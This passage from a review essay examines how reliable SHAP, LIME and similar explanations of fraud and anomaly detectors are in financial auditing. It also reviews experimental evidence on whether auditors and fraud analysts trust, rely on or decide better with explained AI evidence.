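| Average score, nothing known | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average score, "manual" known | 1 | 1 |
| Average score, "Weber" known | 0.10 | 1 |
| Average score, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of "manual"** | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| **Share of "Weber"** | 0 | 0.45 |

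The columns differ only when "Weber" is the only known feature. All of Weber's entries are manual, so in the right-hand column the clerk's name predicts the score as well as the entry type does. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole 0.90, and each is first in half of the orderings.

Both answers are correct. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the use. The 0.90 and 0 describe what the tool computes, so they suit an engineer who wants to know which column it reads. They also suit Weber, because the scores would stay the same if a colleague posted the entries. The 0.45 and 0.45 describe what the data reveal about the score. If the second feature were a customer's nationality, a compliance team would want to know that it predicts the score perfectly, even though the tool never reads it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based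 explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that some researchers see crediting an unused feature in this way as an advantage.

An auditor is more likely to misread the attribution of 0.45 and 0.45. "Posted by Weber: 0.45" looks like evidence against Weber and could lead to an inquiry into a clerk whose job is to post manual entries. An auditor might also take the zero to mean that the user is irrelevant, when Weber posted every flagged entry and is the person to ask, but that mistake seems less harmful.

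Another weakness of the left-hand method is that it can give different reasons for the same scores. Suppose a second tool flags every entry by Weber, and a third flags only manual entries by Weber. All three tools give the same score to every entry in the ledger. Copying from any entry gives the entry type and the clerk 0.90 and 0 for the first tool, 0 and 0.90 for the second, and 0.45 each for the third. These attributions differ only because the method scores combinations that never occur in the ledger, such as an automatic entry by Weber. If the firm retrained its detector every month, the printed reason could move from the entry type to the clerk without any score changing. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same problem for two correlated features, with some of the substituted records falling where the model had little or no training data.

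This dispute was well developed by 2021. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the left-hand version for almost all uses because the other confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, objected to testing a model on records that never occur. Sundararajan and Najmi counted four different quantities called Shapley values. If a screen is labelled only "SHAP value", the auditor can't tell which of them it shows. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey contributed a checklist for reporting such choices.

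Real features seldom match perfectly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) considers two yes/no features that match only some of the time, and a model that uses only the first. If the features match in 80% of records and yes and no are equally common, conditional Shapley values give 0.35 to the first feature and 0.15 to the unused one for a record where both are "yes".

One remedy is to give features that belong together a single share. "Manual entry by Weber" then gets 0.90 under either method. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, when features are correlated, shares for groups of features can represent some very simple functions that separate shares cannot.

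### Reasons that change from run to run

LIME fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of a record, so two runs on the same record can give different reasons. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed governance framework for explanations, credits this finding to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. It adds that a compliance officer cannot defend a reason for refusing a loan if the reason depends on the random seed used to generate the copies.

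KernelSHAP also relies on sampling, so the order of its reasons can change between runs when two shares are close. In the earlier three-feature example, the account and the user each had a share of 0.333. One run might estimate these shares as 0.34 and 0.32, and the next might give the reverse. An auditor who documents only the top reason would write "unusual account" after one run and "unusual user" after the other. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the order still depends on a single sample. It would be more honest to run the explainer several times and show the two reasons as tied.

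A small change to a record can also change the reasons given for its score, and this may be legitimate. If a tree-based model treats amounts above 10,000 differently, entries of 9,990 and 10,010 should have different explanations. If the score jumps along with the reasons, the model is responsible, but if the score hardly moves while the reasons swap ranks, the explainer is suspect.

Researchers have measured stability more often since 2024, usually by repeating the explanation and comparing the rankings. But *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) cites two systematic reviews from 2025 that found no standard protocol. It also notes that common faithfulness tests remove the top features and measure the effect, so the result depends on what replaces them. A supplier's claim of "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also states what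 replaced the removed features. The paper reports its own scores with the test conditions and uncertainty, and sets no fixed pass mark.

### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The interviewees cared most about whether the methods named the same top features. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

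The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on several kinds of model. One data set covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, and another covered 1,000 loan applicants, with 20 features each. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, perhaps because more features allow more possible orders.

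One of their measures overstates agreement. It counts how many of the top five features two methods share, but with only seven features, any two lists of five share at least three. Two random lists would share 71% of their features on average. An auditor comparing short lists of reasons drawn from a small set of fields can expect agreement to be overstated in the same way.

Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a fraud score rises with the payment amount up to 10,000 and then stays level. For a payment of 50,000, a method that measures the slope gives the amount a value of zero, because a slightly larger payment would have the same score. A Shapley method gives the amount a large share, because the payment's score is far above the average. Both values are correct for what each method measures, but a reviewer who sees only the two rankings cannot know that.

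In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to resolve the disagreement. When KernelSHAP disagreed with another method, participants chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time. Popularity is a poor reason to prefer it, and the study had no correct answers to check their choices against.

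Two versions of SHAP can rank the same model's features quite differently. In finance, the 2026 study of Shapley-guided ensembling explained a recurrent neural network with KernelSHAP and with a version built for neural networks. On 200 observations, the rank correlation between the two feature rankings was 0.49. That typically means that about two in three pairs of features appear in the same order, where chance would give one in two. The paper misreads the correlation as a percentage, taking it to mean that the two versions agree on about half of the rankings.

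### Why a zero share may hide a large effect

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable. Suppose a payment model has one input, the amount. The Shapley share of the amount is then the score minus the average score. If a payment of 900 scores 0.30 and the average is also 0.30, the share is zero, whether a payment of 950 would score 0.30 or 0.95. Conversely, the amount can have different shares in two models that behave identically around 900, because the average scores also depend on payments far from 900.

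The theorem applies to methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the difference from the average, and if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's share must depend only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a path from a reference record. Suppose a user sees only a feature's share and tries to infer how the score would respond to a change in that feature. If the model can be any member of a family as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no method of inferring this from the share is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

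This is a worst case, so the researchers also looked at averages. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the share has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on standard data sets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both questions. LIME and methods based on slopes could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

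How much this matters in an audit depends on the question. An auditor who asks why an entry scored above the average gets a correct answer by definition. A correct answer isn't guaranteed for a customer who asks whether a payment of 850 would have gone through, or for an auditor who takes a zero share to mean that the amount doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model with different values to answer such questions. Their experiments used 20 altered copies per feature, which would mean 180 runs for a journal entry with nine attributes. Averaging over 500 background entries takes 500 runs for just one set of known features.

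### Models that hide a feature

Developers can also cause these failures deliberately. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that relies on a feature, such as a customer's race, while LIME or SHAP explanations give little sign of it. Krishna and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such explanations can be manipulated and used for "fair washing", or making a biased model look fair.

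In finance, the danger of a wrong attribution is greatest when the supplier of the explanation benefits from a particular answer, such as a vendor selling a fraud model or a bank defending one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an explanation offered as evidence of fairness proves only that somebody generated an explanation. A reviewer can get better evidence from the model's decisions, for example by having it score real customers who have similar payments but different nationalities and comparing the results. This test doesn't depend on the supplier's choice of explainer, but the reviewer has to make sure that the model tested is the one in use.

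### Tests where the cause is known

To check whether an explanation of a fraud is right, researchers need frauds whose causes they know, which real ledgers seldom provide. Tritscher, Gwinner and colleagues (2022) produced some with a business game, described in *Open ERP System Data For Occupational Fraud Detection*. Five people ran a simulated manufacturer for a year in a real SAP system, a type of ERP software, which runs a company's purchasing, production, sales and accounts. One of them also committed frauds, up to two per simulated month, as instructed by an auditing expert.

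The researchers modelled twelve kinds of fraud. In one, the buyer overpays a supplier in return for a kickback, so the amount no longer fits the quantity. In another, an employee orders goods that the company doesn't need and steals them. In each fraudulent transaction, experts then marked every field that pointed to the fraud.

The researchers left some of the frauds out of the ready-made data sets because nothing in the accounting tables distinguishes them from normal business. Changing a delivery address to a private one, for instance, does not alter the invoice. A detector restricted to those tables could flag such a transaction only by chance, and any reason attributed to the flag would be wrong.

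In their 2023 review, Tritscher and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal transactions and explained its scores for 86 fraudulent ones. They measured how well each explanation method ranked the expert-marked fields above the others, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Stand-in for absent features | Score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Nearest normal record | 56.0 (15.1) |
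| SHAP | Average of the training data | 74.4 (17.1) |
| SHAP | Zeros | 82.1 (14.2) |
| SHAP | Nearby values chosen to lower the anomaly score | 88.6 (11.2) |
| LIME | Average of the training data | 75.7 (3.9) |
| Integrated Gradients | Nearby values chosen to lower the anomaly score | 90.8 (11.9) |
| Slope multiplied by the record's value | None needed | 88.1 (13.0) |
| Random numbers multiplied by the record's value | None needed | 52.3 (13.0) |
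| Random numbers | None needed | 22.7 (7.0) |

The choice of stand-in matters more than the choice between SHAP and LIME. When the stand-in is the nearest normal record, SHAP barely beats the better of the two random baselines. That record may resemble the fraud so closely that swapping in its values removes little of what is odd. SHAP reaches 88.6 when the stand-in values are chosen to lower the anomaly score, as in the 2020 method described earlier. Multiplying the slope by the record's value does about as well, takes little compute, and needs no stand-in.

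A random order of fields should score 50 on average, but plain random numbers scored 22.7 on the benchmark. The procedure evidently favours some fields even without a real explanation, so a method's margin over "random" depends on which random baseline the reader picks.

The 86 transactions come from only about 11 separate frauds in one simulated company, according to the 2022 paper's counts, because one fraud can create several transactions. The standard deviations therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

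These scores also mix the two errors. The experts marked what was wrong with the transaction, so a faithful explanation loses points whenever the autoencoder relied on something else. To reduce this problem, the researchers explained their second-best detector, because the best one made erratic decisions. This makes the comparison of explainers fairer, but a firm that buys the most accurate detector may get worse explanations than the table suggests. The University of Würzburg's *Our paper "Towards Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection" has been accepted* summarises an earlier study of the same kind of data, which found that high detection performance does not necessarily come with good explanations.

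*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) gives more reason to test each detector's explanations separately. It tried reading reasons directly from an Isolation Forest by listing the features on the path that isolates a record and giving more weight to early splits. On synthetic data with known causes, this scored 0.498 and 0.499, where a random ranking scores 0.5. On 33 real data sets, it was more faithful than SHAP on 3% of them, the same rate as a random ranking. These results are unsurprising because an Isolation Forest chooses its splits at random. Reasons read from another detector, ECOD, were far better. Taking an explanation from inside the model therefore doesn't guarantee that it is good. The paper's strongest results are for its own method, so other researchers should repeat the comparison.

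Another benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), builds artificial tables in which each feature's correct share is known for every record. Its own method scored best on individual records. On real tables, where the true shares are unavailable, the benchmark could test only the overall ranking of features, and the methods came within about 1.7% of each other. A supplier could therefore show that its explainer ranks features sensibly across a whole ledger even though it gives poor reasons for the individual entries an auditor reads.

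For numerical fields, a much simpler method sometimes does better than an autoencoder. On the card-fraud data that Sattarov and colleagues used, a method that looked at each numerical column separately scored 0.819 at finding the altered fields, compared with 0.784 for their denoising autoencoder. The researchers had shifted each altered number by a random amount, typically three to five standard deviations, and many such values stand out without reference to the other columns. For categorical columns, the simple method used only how common each value was and scored 0.325, while the autoencoder scored 0.766. A firm should run the simple check on its numerical columns before paying for a more elaborate one.

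### Measuring and reducing the faults

Defenders of attribution can reply that most of these faults are engineering problems. The table above supports them, since a better stand-in raised SHAP's score from 56.0 to 88.6. The same review covers layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers one at a time. One change to how that method treats the input raised its score from 65.3 to 88.0.

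Measuring the faults is also becoming easier. The University of Würzburg's *Our Paper "Data Generation for Explainable Occupational Fraud Detection" was accepted* (2024) describes a simulation that produces company data with labelled frauds, so researchers don't need experts to mark every field. The group uses the simulated frauds to choose settings for an explainer and then applies it to a company's unlabelled data. In tests on two data sets, the procedure distinguished good explainers from bad ones. It may still favour explainers that suit the simulated frauds over those that suit the real ones.

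For correlated features, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes showing both kinds of answer together. For Weber's entry, the clerk's name would get a share of 0 because the tool does not use it, and a separate figure for what the name reveals through its link with manual entries. This removes the ambiguity, but a busy reviewer would have to understand two numbers when one was already hard to read.

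The defence is strongest for model debugging. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that may depend on either weight or body mass index, which rise and fall together. Copying absent values from any record shows which of the two the model uses. An engineer can look at thousands of explanations at once, notice that a suspicious feature keeps appearing, remove it and retrain. A few wrong explanations do little harm, because retraining tests the engineer's suspicion.

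An auditor reviewing one flagged entry cannot average results over thousands of entries and usually cannot retrain the model. But the auditor's tool could offer a button that replaces the value named in the attribution with a common one and scores the entry again. If the score stays high, the attribution gave the wrong reason for the model's score. If the score falls, the auditor still has to check the invoice to see whether the entry itself is wrong.

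## Do explanations make auditors trust and rely on these systems more?

Even a sound flag with a sound explanation is useless if the auditor ignores it. One possible reason auditors ignore flags is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Önkal and colleagues showed people identical share price forecasts and found that people relied on them more when they believed a human had made them. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people still preferred their own predictions of students' performance after learning that an algorithm's were more accurate.

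Auditors' trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it, so it matters which one a study measured. Researchers have usually measured reliance by asking auditors to make a decision in a hypothetical audit, but when they tested explanations of anomaly detectors, they asked auditors only for opinions.

### When auditors discount a machine

Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, who averaged about four years' experience. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in 2022 as *Man Versus Machine*. Each senior led a hypothetical bank audit and examined the bank's allowance for loan losses, which is the sum set aside for loans it doesn't expect to recover, so a smaller allowance means a higher profit.

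The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The firm had used three price indexes to update the values of the property that secured the loans, while the bank's managers had used only the two that gave the highest values.

Some seniors read that the firm's human valuation specialists had produced this evidence, and others read that an AI system called Amadeus had. The reports were identical, including the description of the method. The client's process also varied, with the bank either updating the values uniformly from detailed market data or leaving them to its loan officers' judgment. Each senior then proposed a correction to the accounts. This measures reliance, because a senior who fully accepted the firm's evidence would propose the whole $28 million.

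| Source of the firm's evidence | Client used a uniform method | Client used loan officers' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.81 million | $22.13 million |
| AI system | $11.20 million | $19.94 million |

The audit seniors discounted the AI system's evidence only when the client's process looked orderly. In that case, they proposed adjustments equal to 40% of the potential misstatement, compared with 71% when the same evidence came from people. When the client relied on its loan officers, the source of the evidence made no significant difference.

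The seniors' ratings suggest how this happened. They rated the client's evidence more highly when the process was uniform, regardless of who or what had produced the firm's evidence. But a high rating clearly reduced the proposed correction only among seniors who had read the AI system's evidence. They apparently found the AI system easier to overrule once they had a reason that seemed respectable. The reason was weak, because the uniform process left as much room for bias. For example, changing one price index would change the value of the property behind every loan.

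Commerford and colleagues removed 29 audit seniors who misremembered the source of the evidence or the client's method. With all 199 included, the finding that the client's method mattered more when the evidence came from AI was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Including people who misread the case adds noise to the comparison, but auditors misread real files too. Only 4% of the seniors had worked with an AI system on an audit, so some of the effect may have come from unfamiliarity, which should have faded since.

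People, including auditors, will evidently accept an opaque system if they think it suits the task. *Study: Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (Gies Business, 2025) describes two experiments by Commerford and Ulla on valuing a patent, one with experienced auditors and one with people with business degrees standing in for corporate managers. Both groups relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on a fixed one, even though the learning algorithm is harder to inspect. The preference was stronger when the patent's value was hard to estimate.

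### What more detail changes

If auditors discount a machine because they can't see its reasoning, showing more of the reasoning should help. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this with 98 audit managers, who averaged about seven years' experience. The managers examined the amount a fictional car insurer had set aside for claims. The client's figure was $560 million and the specialist's was $588 million, again a gap of $28 million. The gap came from a forecast of how much people would drive after the pandemic.

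The specialist was either a person or an AI system, and the specialist's memo was either brief or added a section on the factors behind the driving forecast. The study again measured the proposed correction.

| Specialist | Brief memo | Memo with the factors behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human | $19.20 million | $15.74 million |
| AI system | $12.76 million | $16.66 million |

With the brief memo, the managers relied much less on the AI system than on the human, but the gap disappeared with the longer memo. Commerford and Holman argue that people who can't examine the evidence fall back on simple cues, such as whether the adviser is human, and that more detail lets them judge the evidence itself.

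This result is weaker than it looks. The rise from $12.76 million to $16.66 million for the AI system has a p-value of 0.10, and the fall for the human specialist has a p-value of 0.13. Both are one-tailed, so they count only differences in the predicted direction, and the more usual two-tailed test would double them. The study's main statistical test gives weight only to the two groups with brief memos. It confirms that those groups differed but provides little evidence by itself about whether the extra detail changed anything.

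The extra detail also didn't raise reliance overall. Averaged over the two kinds of specialist, the proposed correction was about $16 million with either memo. The detail made the managers more favourable to the machine and less favourable to the human specialist.

The managers' stated views did not match their decisions, so a survey would have found no aversion to the AI system. They agreed slightly more strongly that their firm approved of the AI system as a source of evidence (6.18 out of 7, compared with 5.72 for the human specialist), but those with the brief memo relied on the AI system less.

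Holmstrom's (2021) doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, came closer to varying explainability itself. In its experiment, 161 auditors from two of the four largest firms, nearly all of them seniors, tested the amount a client had set aside for product warranties. They used a tool to produce their own estimate, which came out well above the client's. Some saw an Excel calculation that linked the inputs to the result. Others read that a predictive model had calculated the estimate, and saw only the inputs and the result.

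Holmstrom also varied the auditors' sense of ownership. Some chose which product factors the estimate would take into account, while others read that their team had already chosen. Holmstrom had fixed the estimate's dollar value in advance, so the choice did not affect it. The auditors then rated, on an 11-point scale, how likely the client's figure was to be materially wrong. Holmstrom treated a higher rating as greater reliance on the auditors' own estimate.

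Neither variation had any effect in the full sample. The average rating was 5.44 with the visible calculation and 5.46 with the hidden one. Holmstrom then split the auditors by how familiar they were with warranties, and a pattern appeared:

| | Calculation visible, team chose factors | Calculation visible, auditor chose | Calculation hidden, team chose | Calculation hidden, auditor chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
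| More familiar with warranties | 5.69 | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.38 |
| Less familiar | 5.46 | 5.26 | 6.48 | 5.22 |

Auditors who knew about warranties were wary of a hidden model in which they had played no part, while those who knew little relied on it most. Holmstrom suggests that the less familiar group may have relied on it "blindly" because they didn't know what to question. If that is right, a hidden calculation leads knowledgeable auditors to rely on a tool too little and inexperienced ones to rely on it too much.

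The evidence for this is thin because the split came after the main result had failed, the 4.08 comes from only 12 people, and the three-way pattern of visibility, choice and familiarity has a p-value of 0.085.

Still, the dissertation and the experiment with managers had similar results. When the team chose the factors, showing the calculation moved the two groups of auditors from 4.08 and 6.48 to 5.69 and 5.46. The longer memo brought the two kinds of specialist to within $1 million of each other. In both cases, showing more of the reasoning seems to have reduced the influence of things other than the evidence while leaving average reliance about the same. Explanations may therefore not make an audit firm's staff use a tool more, even if the explanations do some good.

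### The auditor's view of their own skills

Some resistance to AI may have little to do with how the system works. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch, Stirnkorb and Yamoah (2026) report two experiments with highly experienced auditors recruited through audit firms in the Netherlands. When the auditors ranked their professional skills, they mostly put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and data analytics and IT near the bottom.

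The researchers asked some auditors to write about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. The auditors then assessed a discount rate that a client's managers had proposed for estimating an asset's fair value. A discount rate converts future income into today's money, and small changes in it can greatly alter the result. A payment of $1 million due in ten years is worth about $386,000 today at a 10% rate and about $463,000 at 8%. The managers' rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist told every auditor so. The specialist's work differed only in whether it used AI more or less heavily.

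Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to the specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also judged the specialist less competent, although the specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every group. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice.

In the second experiment, a third group wrote about their commute (Moone, 2026, *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). The auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group did, which fits the researchers' suspicion that many auditors already feel inadequate about AI without being reminded of it.

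The experiments measured reliance. When auditors gave the AI-based advice less weight, they were more willing to accept the managers' aggressive estimate. Caution about a machine is easy to mistake for professional scepticism, the questioning attitude that auditing standards require, but these auditors should have been more sceptical of the managers.

Peecher and colleagues recommend such writing exercises as a first step for audit firms. The exercise works through auditors' mood, since writing about their analytical skills doesn't show whether the specialist's advice is good. Its effect counted as an improvement because the advice in the experiments was always good. With bad advice, the same exercise might have made the auditors' decisions worse.

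Colleagues' opinions also matter, because a senior who acts on a tool's output has to convince a manager. NC State (2026), in *Study: Past Help Colors Perceptions of Auditors’ Tech Work*, reports on research about seniors who had previously consulted specialists in audit data analytics. Managers saw these seniors as more competent but questioned the work they then did alone. This result concerns managers' perceptions rather than their reliance on a tool, but it suggests that a good explanation may not be enough to get a senior's finding accepted.

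### Opinions about explained flags

For anomaly detectors, the evidence from auditors is much thinner. Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022), in *XAI in the Audit Domain*, took 6,643 journal entries from the domestic revenue account of a food company. An autoencoder had already sorted them into regular and suspicious entries. The researchers trained three other models to reproduce its labels and explained those instead:

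- a decision tree
- a logistic regression, which multiplies the odds of "suspicious" by a fixed factor for each feature
- a surrogate neural network, which they explained with SHAP

The approach assumes that a model that copies the autoencoder's labels also relies on the same fields, but the three tools in the Weber example gave identical scores while relying on different fields.

The most important field differed across the three models. The tree relied mostly on whether an entry was a debit or a credit. In the logistic regression, the amount mattered most, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of "suspicious" by about 47. The regression and the neural network ranked the posting key very high, while the tree ignored it. A posting key is an SAP code that determines, among other things, whether a line is a debit or a credit. In the regression, one posting key and the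 debit marker both multiplied the odds by 12.33, which suggests that they appear in the same entries. The tree probably used only one of them because the other added no information. An auditor who saw only the tree's ranking would have concluded that the posting key was irrelevant.

Nine auditors took part in the evaluation, and five of them had no more than three years' experience. They ranked 19 fields by relevance and compared their ranking with the models' rankings. They then rated nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The ratings are stated views, and the study did not measure whether the auditors would have acted on a flag.

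The auditors considered machine learning useful for audit work and explanations very important for using it in practice. But they rated how well the explanations matched their expectations at only about 3, just below neutral. They attributed the mismatch to technical fields such as the posting key and the transaction code, where people find it hard to see patterns, and said that these gave them new insights. They were also surprised that the explanations sometimes marked very common values as suspicious.

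A mismatch of this kind may mean that the model found something auditors overlook, or that the explanation is wrong. The nine auditors had no way of telling which, and most of them chose the first interpretation. Gnoss and colleagues conclude that explanations capture knowledge of the field and are necessary for bringing machine learning into audit practice. The nine auditors' opinions support the claim that auditors want explanations, but they don't show that the explanations were right.

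The auditors also wanted to tell the system which fields to prioritise. This could improve a detector, since auditors know things about a client that aren't in the ledger, but it could also make them rely on the detector more without improving it. In Holmstrom's experiment, auditors familiar with warranties rated the hidden model 5.38 when they chose the factors and 4.08 when they didn't, although the choice did not change the estimate. The groups were so small that this difference could be chance (p = 0.12).

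*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (Lodhi, 2026) describes a system for a bank's internal auditors. An Isolation Forest scores each transaction on its amount, its hour, the number of transactions from the same account in 24 hours, and whether the location is new. A dashboard shows the SHAP value of each feature. Lodhi tested the system on 10,000 synthetic transactions, 500 of which had deliberately extreme values.

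Five professionals with experience in banking audit and regulatory compliance each reviewed the explanations for 20 flagged transactions. They rated the quality of the explanations 4.3 out of 5 on average. They particularly liked that the attributions gave them wording for their audit findings.

Lodhi concludes that explanations "measurably improve" auditors' confidence and the quality of their decisions, but the study measured neither. The professionals made no decisions, and nobody reviewed the same flags without explanations. The explanations were also unusually easy to get right because the anomalies were extreme values of single features. The test did not include unusual combinations of ordinary values, which SHAP explains less well.

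The comment about wording should worry an audit firm a little. If the attribution goes straight into the audit file, the recorded reason may describe the model correctly but the transaction wrongly. High ratings can't reveal this error, including those that professionals gave RDLI's prose explanations of crypto transactions.

*Understanding the acceptance and resistance of Explainable AI in financial auditing* (2025), a thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, combined interviews with a survey based on standard theories of why people adopt or resist technology. Most of the factors in these theories had no significant effect after correction for the number of tests, but trust in the system and earlier experience with AI were linked to both acceptance and resistance. The link with trust is not very informative, because people who say they trust a system will usually also say they would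 accept it. The link with experience is more useful to firms, because they can give people practice. Interviewees also raised concerns that explanations can't resolve, including privacy, legal risk and environmental impact.

### From estimates to alerts

Nearly everything known about auditors' reliance on AI comes from a task other than anomaly detection. All the experiments that measured reliance concern accounting estimates: loan losses, insurance claims, warranties, a patent and a discount rate. The three on loan losses, claims and warranties included 429 auditors in total. The two evaluations of explained anomaly flags included 14 people and recorded only opinions.

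The tasks differ in ways that could change the result. In the estimate experiments, the auditor had a single piece of machine evidence, and it was good, so discounting it was a mistake. Most of a journal-entry detector's flags are false, so an auditor is right to dismiss most of them. That auditor's low reliance may come from experience with the detector rather than aversion to machines.

The client's role is also different when a system flags an entry. The managers in the loan-loss case were confident in their method and wanted no adjustment, and auditors discounted the AI system only when that method looked orderly. With a flagged entry, the client hasn't offered a competing figure, at least until the auditor asks about it. A flag is also much easier to check, because the auditor can look at the invoice behind the entry, while this year's eventual loan losses aren't yet known. Both differences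 suggest aversion should be weaker for alerts, though no one seems to have tested this with auditors.

The explanations differ too. The longer memo in the insurance experiment explained why people would drive more, and a manager could compare those reasons with their own knowledge. A SHAP value such as "user: 0.33" shows how much a feature contributed to the model's output, which gives an auditor no comparable reasoning to judge. The benefit of the longer memo may therefore not carry over to feature attributions.

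### Deserved and undeserved reliance

Supporters of explanations argue that auditors reject good advice from machines out of prejudice, and that giving reasons overcomes it. The loan-loss experiment shows that this prejudice exists, at least under some conditions. The insurance experiment modestly supports the claim that explanations help, since the difference between human and machine advice disappeared when managers could read the reasons.

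The opposing view is that explanations raise trust whether or not the system deserves it. Auditors and their firms worry about undeserved trust. In a survey by the audit-software company Caseware, cited by Peecher and colleagues, 88% of auditors believed that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* reports that some auditors fear relying too much on AI, and that opinions vary with position and experience. Seethamraju and Hecimovic found audit firms ready to limit automation bias, the habit of following a system's output when it is wrong, by controlling where staff use AI tools, making the tools more visible and training junior auditors.

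The evidence for this second view is indirect, because none of the experiments with auditors included a wrong explanation. Auditors' reliance rose after a writing exercise that had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. In the warranty experiment, those who understood the subject least relied most on the model they couldn't inspect. If factors like these can affect reliance, a fluent but wrong explanation probably can too.

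The two views are compatible, since the same explanation could reduce one auditor's prejudice against the system and give another false confidence in it. Detailed reasons probably reduce the penalty that auditors apply to a machine, but the evidence covers only estimates and the size of the effect is uncertain. It is unknown whether feature attributions do the same for anomaly flags. *Challenges for Leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Audit Procedures* (Gu, Duan and Vasarhelyi, 2025) lists auditors' attitudes to explanations as one challenge, and verifying the explanations and the variation between methods as others. A firm that addresses only attitudes would be teaching its staff to accept unchecked explanations.

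An experiment can show whether explanations improve auditors' judgment or only persuade them only if some of the flags are wrong. Suppose auditors follow up half of all flags when they see no explanations. If explanations raise this to 80% for genuine anomalies and lower it to 20% for false alarms, they have helped auditors tell the two apart. If the rate rises to 80% for both, the explanations have only persuaded auditors to follow up more flags.

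Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) plan an experiment close to this in *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*. Participants will read about a fraud-detection system that is either accurate or inaccurate and either explains its output or doesn't. If an explanation raises trust in the inaccurate system as much as in the accurate one, that would be the first direct support for the second view in accounting. However, the study plans to measure stated trust, which can differ greatly from what people do, as the managers in the insurance experiment showed. Experiments with fraud analysts provide better evidence about decisions.

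## Do explanations help reviewers make better decisions?

A large online shop uses a model to score card payments for fraud from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approves payments that score below 500 (82% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (about 3%). Analysts review the payments in between, so the model is unsure about most of the cases they see. Two experiments tested whether explanations of the score improved the decisions of three professional analysts who knew the review system.

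To learn whether explanations help reviewers, researchers have to compare a score and its explanation with the score alone, since the score may help by itself. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that a medical study left out this comparison. The study's five anaesthetists were better at detecting the risk of low blood oxygen with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with only their own knowledge, but the predictions alone may have produced all of the improvement.

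### A sample that was half fraud

Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the earlier of the two experiments, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that sells fraud-detection software. The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, such as the addresses and the card's history. They then also saw the model's score, and in the last stage the score and the six features that contributed most to it. The six features came from TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (which, like TreeSHAP, explains models made of decision trees).

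With only the payment details, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per payment. With the score, they took 44.6 seconds but were right only 51.0% of the time. With explanations, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, and it was highest with SHAP. Explanations therefore seemed to restore much of the accuracy lost when the analysts saw the score.

The evidence for this recovery was weak. Even with a lenient threshold of p < 0.10, Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any explanation method and the score alone. The sample was also unrealistically heavy in fraud: half the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those analysts usually review. The analysts probably expected about the usual rate, and with the score on screen they approved about 77% of the payments. Approving every payment would have given them 50% accuracy.

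### Counting mistakes in money

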